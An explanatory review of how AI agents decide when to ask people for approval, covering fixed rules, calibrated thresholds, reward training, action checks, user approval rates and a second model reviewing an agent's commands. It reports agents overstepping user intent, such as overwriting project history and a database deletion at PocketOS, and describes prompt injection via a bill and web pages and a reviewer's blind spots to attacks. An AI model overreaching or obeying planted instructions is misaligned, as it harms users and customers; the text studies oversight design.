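An instruction to quit when in doubt leaves the model to decide how much doubt is too much. A developer can instead set the limit in the software around the model, calibrate it on past tasks or train the model with rewards. With any of these methods, someone has to answer the agent's requests. For coding agents that is usually the user, and recent figures suggest that users approve many requests without reading them.

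### Fixed rules for types of action

The simplest method is a list of actions that need approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its developers label each type of action in advance. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval, while those that never are, such as scrolling, go ahead without it. Clicking a button might do nothing important or might place an order, so a language model checks each click to determine whether it needs approval.

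A fixed rule, such as asking before any irreversible action, applies even when the agent fails to notice a risk, and it may cause few interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public programming interface, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask about four of them. However, Claude classified the actions with limited knowledge of each agent's surroundings, and the share will be higher in some jobs than in others.

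Users also disagree about when an agent should ask for approval. In a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary.

Magentic-UI can also ask for help when a task is unclear or the agent is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues had no data on the right moment to interrupt, so they wrote the instruction for this by trying out the system. An agent's half-finished task has no record like those used in classification, which show whether the model or the expert was right on each past case.

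Simulated users are a possible substitute. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none. Only part of the gain therefore came from the agent's questions.

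### Asking when several actions are plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Villate-Castillo and colleagues later applied the same method to toxic comments. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The system, KnowNo, uses a language model to write four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps those at or above a cut-off. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

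The cut-off comes from *N* past scenarios for which the designer knows the correct option. The designer sorts them by the probability the model gave to the correct option, from highest to lowest. For a target failure rate ε, the cut-off is the probability at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, that is position 341. Suppose the probability there is 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

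This procedure guarantees that the set contains the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios, averaged over the possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the calibration set they collected. To extend the guarantee to whole tasks with several steps, they score each past task by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps.

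The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained, but the system still met its target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2. The guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the past ones. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the model's text input describes the objects fully, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

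In a test of sorting toy food to suit a person's tastes, a robot using KnowNo completed 74% of tasks, against a target of 75%. It asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a method that used the same probabilities without calibration. Across all experiments, KnowNo reduced the help needed by 10% to 24%.

For irreversible actions, an average failure rate is a weak guarantee because it counts putting the metal bowl in the microwave the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate also takes a lot of data. The position in the formula can't be greater than *N*, so *N* must be at least 1/ε − 1. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs 9,999 labelled scenarios, and with fewer the robot would have to ask every time. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step scenarios, so labelling 9,999 would take about 100 hours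 at that rate.

### Training without the expert

Post-hoc training needs records of the expert's decisions, but a developer may have to train an agent before its expert is available. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), using 19 simulated environments that included mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. At each step, a policy decides whether the agent or an expert is in control. The agent has mastered its training tasks, but the test tasks are different, and the expert is available only during testing.

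Danesh and colleagues choose the policy by simulating the test. They train a second agent on only a few tasks, which makes it weak, and use it as the agent that needs help, with the original agent as the expert. They then select the policy that best shares control between the two.

Policies chosen in this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments, but no single method came first in more than three. Handing over control at random, at a rate tuned in the imitation test, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

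To find what limited the methods, Danesh and colleagues also trained policies on the test tasks with the real expert, which a developer in this position could not do. These policies performed substantially better in ten environments. Using the test results to choose the best of the original policies made little difference in most environments. The main weakness was therefore the policies themselves, most of which compared a measure of confidence or unfamiliarity with a threshold. The experts in these tests were programs that never tired, and each step of their help carried the same penalty.

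### Rewarding useful questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, point out a flaw in training a language model to imitate good questioners. In their task, the model must work out which item in a shop a customer means. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and each question subtracts 0.1. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, answering immediately scores 2*p* − 1 on average. Asking a question that identifies the item and then answering scores 0.9. The model should therefore ask when *p* is below 95%. If each question subtracted 0.5, it should ask only when *p* is below 75%.

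Imitation can't teach the model to make this adjustment, because the training loss penalizes a needless question and a wrong answer in the same way, as departures from the example. Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore leave the language model as it is after imitation training and have it write one question and one answer at each turn. A small separate component learns from rewards which of the two is worth more. With this method, the model asked the ideal number of questions more consistently than with two established reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer. Two-thirds of the real training cases needed no question, so always asking would have produced many useless ones.

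In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained agents to ask questions during longer programming and database tasks. They obscured three to five facts in each task so that the agent usually discovers a gap only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for the obscured ones. It asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant.

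The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks. It earned a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks of the same kind, the trained model found more of the gaps, asked a smaller share of needless questions, and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved its questions in database tasks.

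This reward still allows many needless questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new gap earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end. A question is then worth asking if it has more than a 15% chance of being useful (0.1/0.65). At that threshold, about five out of six questions would waste the user's time. A developer can raise the penalty if users tire easily. But every task in the study had gaps, so the results can't show whether the trained model would pester someone whose instructions were complete. The reward also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a question that prevents a deletion earns as much as one about the format of a date.

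An agent can also hand its work to a stronger model instead of a person. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model keeps updating its estimated chance of success and hands the task over when it predicts a net benefit from doing so. The gain depends on the estimate being calibrated, and the paper leaves open whether current language models are calibrated well enough.

### A last choice before the action runs

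Training changes what an agent proposes, but a developer can also add a check between the proposal and its execution. In *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the check compares the proposed action with an alternative and picks the one with the higher estimated value. It learns these estimates from past outcomes. It also keeps the user's instructions separate from text the agent has read elsewhere. For example, the user might want a bill paid into account B, while an attacker has added a line to the bill directing payment to account C. The agent is allowed to take the amount from the bill but not the recipient, so the check should reject a transfer to C.

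On a benchmark of tool calls, PROVISO missed one of about 340 unsafe calls and blocked five harmless ones, while the best earlier guard missed 33 unsafe calls. Yan and colleagues fitted a separate version to each benchmark, and fitting one requires labelled outcomes from the setting where the agent will work. They did not test attacks designed to fool PROVISO.

PROVISO's alternative is a refusal or another course of action, never a question to the user, so it works like a reject option. This suits planted instructions, which the agent should ignore, better than unclear requests, which the user could quickly clarify. A developer could add "ask the user" as another alternative, but estimating its value would take data on how well users answer. Yan and colleagues still recommend that people confirm irreversible actions.

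### How often users approve

Anthropic published such data for its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

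In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to users watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

That may be true, but not every interruption is a sign of oversight. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People who struggle with the product may also leave long before their 750th session. Watching for trouble works only if the harm is slow enough to stop, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

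### Telling safe requests from unread ones

An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the requests are safe or that nobody reads them. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A careful user rejects all of these, plus another 2% of requests for other reasons, while a careless user rejects 3% at random. Both approve 97%, but *d* in the formula for the value of asking, the share of harmful actions the user catches, is 100% for the careful user and 3% for the careless one.

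A developer can measure *d* by planting requests known to be dangerous and making sure approving them has no effect. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in a practice coding environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

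The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were obvious. Real overreach is harder to spot because it often looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automated reviewer to replace the requests.

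If the figures are roughly right, they change which requests are worth making. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and a review costs $5. Asking saves a net $1 on average if the reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions, but loses $3.64 if the reviewer catches 13.6%. If the possible loss is $1,000,000, asking saves a net $131 at the 13.6% catch rate, and $45 even at 5%. Inattentive users are therefore a good reason to stop asking about moderate risks, but not about the most serious ones.

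Planted requests could also appear in ordinary use. They would need to be as subtle as real mistakes and fairly rare, because users who expect tests may read more carefully than usual. A single test per person shows how attentive users are as a group but provides very little information about any one of them.

### Users compared with radiologists and moderators

The user is a better expert than any radiologist or moderator in one respect, because only the user knows what they meant by "clean up old branches". But the agent may ask them to approve a shell command whose effects they don't understand, whereas radiologists have trained for years to read the images they receive, and moderators have a written policy to apply. This may be why users reject so many more plans than single actions, since a plan describes the work in terms they can judge. Plans may also need changing more often.

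Reading exams is a radiologist's job, and in the German PRAIM study radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds even on exams tagged as normal. But people use agents so that they can do something else. Anthropic says that users can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission requests, often in the middle of a project. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time would defeat its purpose. Another noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

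In double reading, a second radiologist can catch the first one's mistake, and people can appeal a content moderator's decision. Usually nobody checks what an agent's user approves. Users have a strong reason to be careful with their own files, but at a company like PocketOS, a mistake also harms customers.

Radiologists can learn from later diagnoses which cancers they missed. An agent's user soon notices if a program stops working, but may never find out that a password has leaked. Even if a hundred approved actions were all harmless, the rule of three would show only that the rate of harm is probably below 3%. Yet a hundred approvals without visible trouble can make reading the requests seem pointless.

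Better requests could make up for some of this. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get several questions at once. Four wanted a third choice besides approving and rejecting, so they could tell the agent what to do differently.

### Review by another model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with review by a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve a command, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

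A fast filter checks each action first, and the reviewer reasons at length only about those the filter flags. Some routine actions, such as reading files, skip review altogether.

| | Fast filter alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions by Anthropic staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

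In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had misread the user's wishes in the same way. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of harmful actions will together miss 4% if their errors are unrelated, but still 20% if their errors are identical. A reviewer from the same model family as the agent may well be closer to the second case.

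People and models can share errors too. In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, though about 16 would be expected if the errors were unrelated. Having the testers check everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and it could have missed the same things as the reviewer.

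Outsiders can look for such blind spots. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, wrote synthetic attacks on the reviewer, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also did better on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The results from the planted commands suggest that human review will work only if requests for it are rare enough for people to keep reading them.
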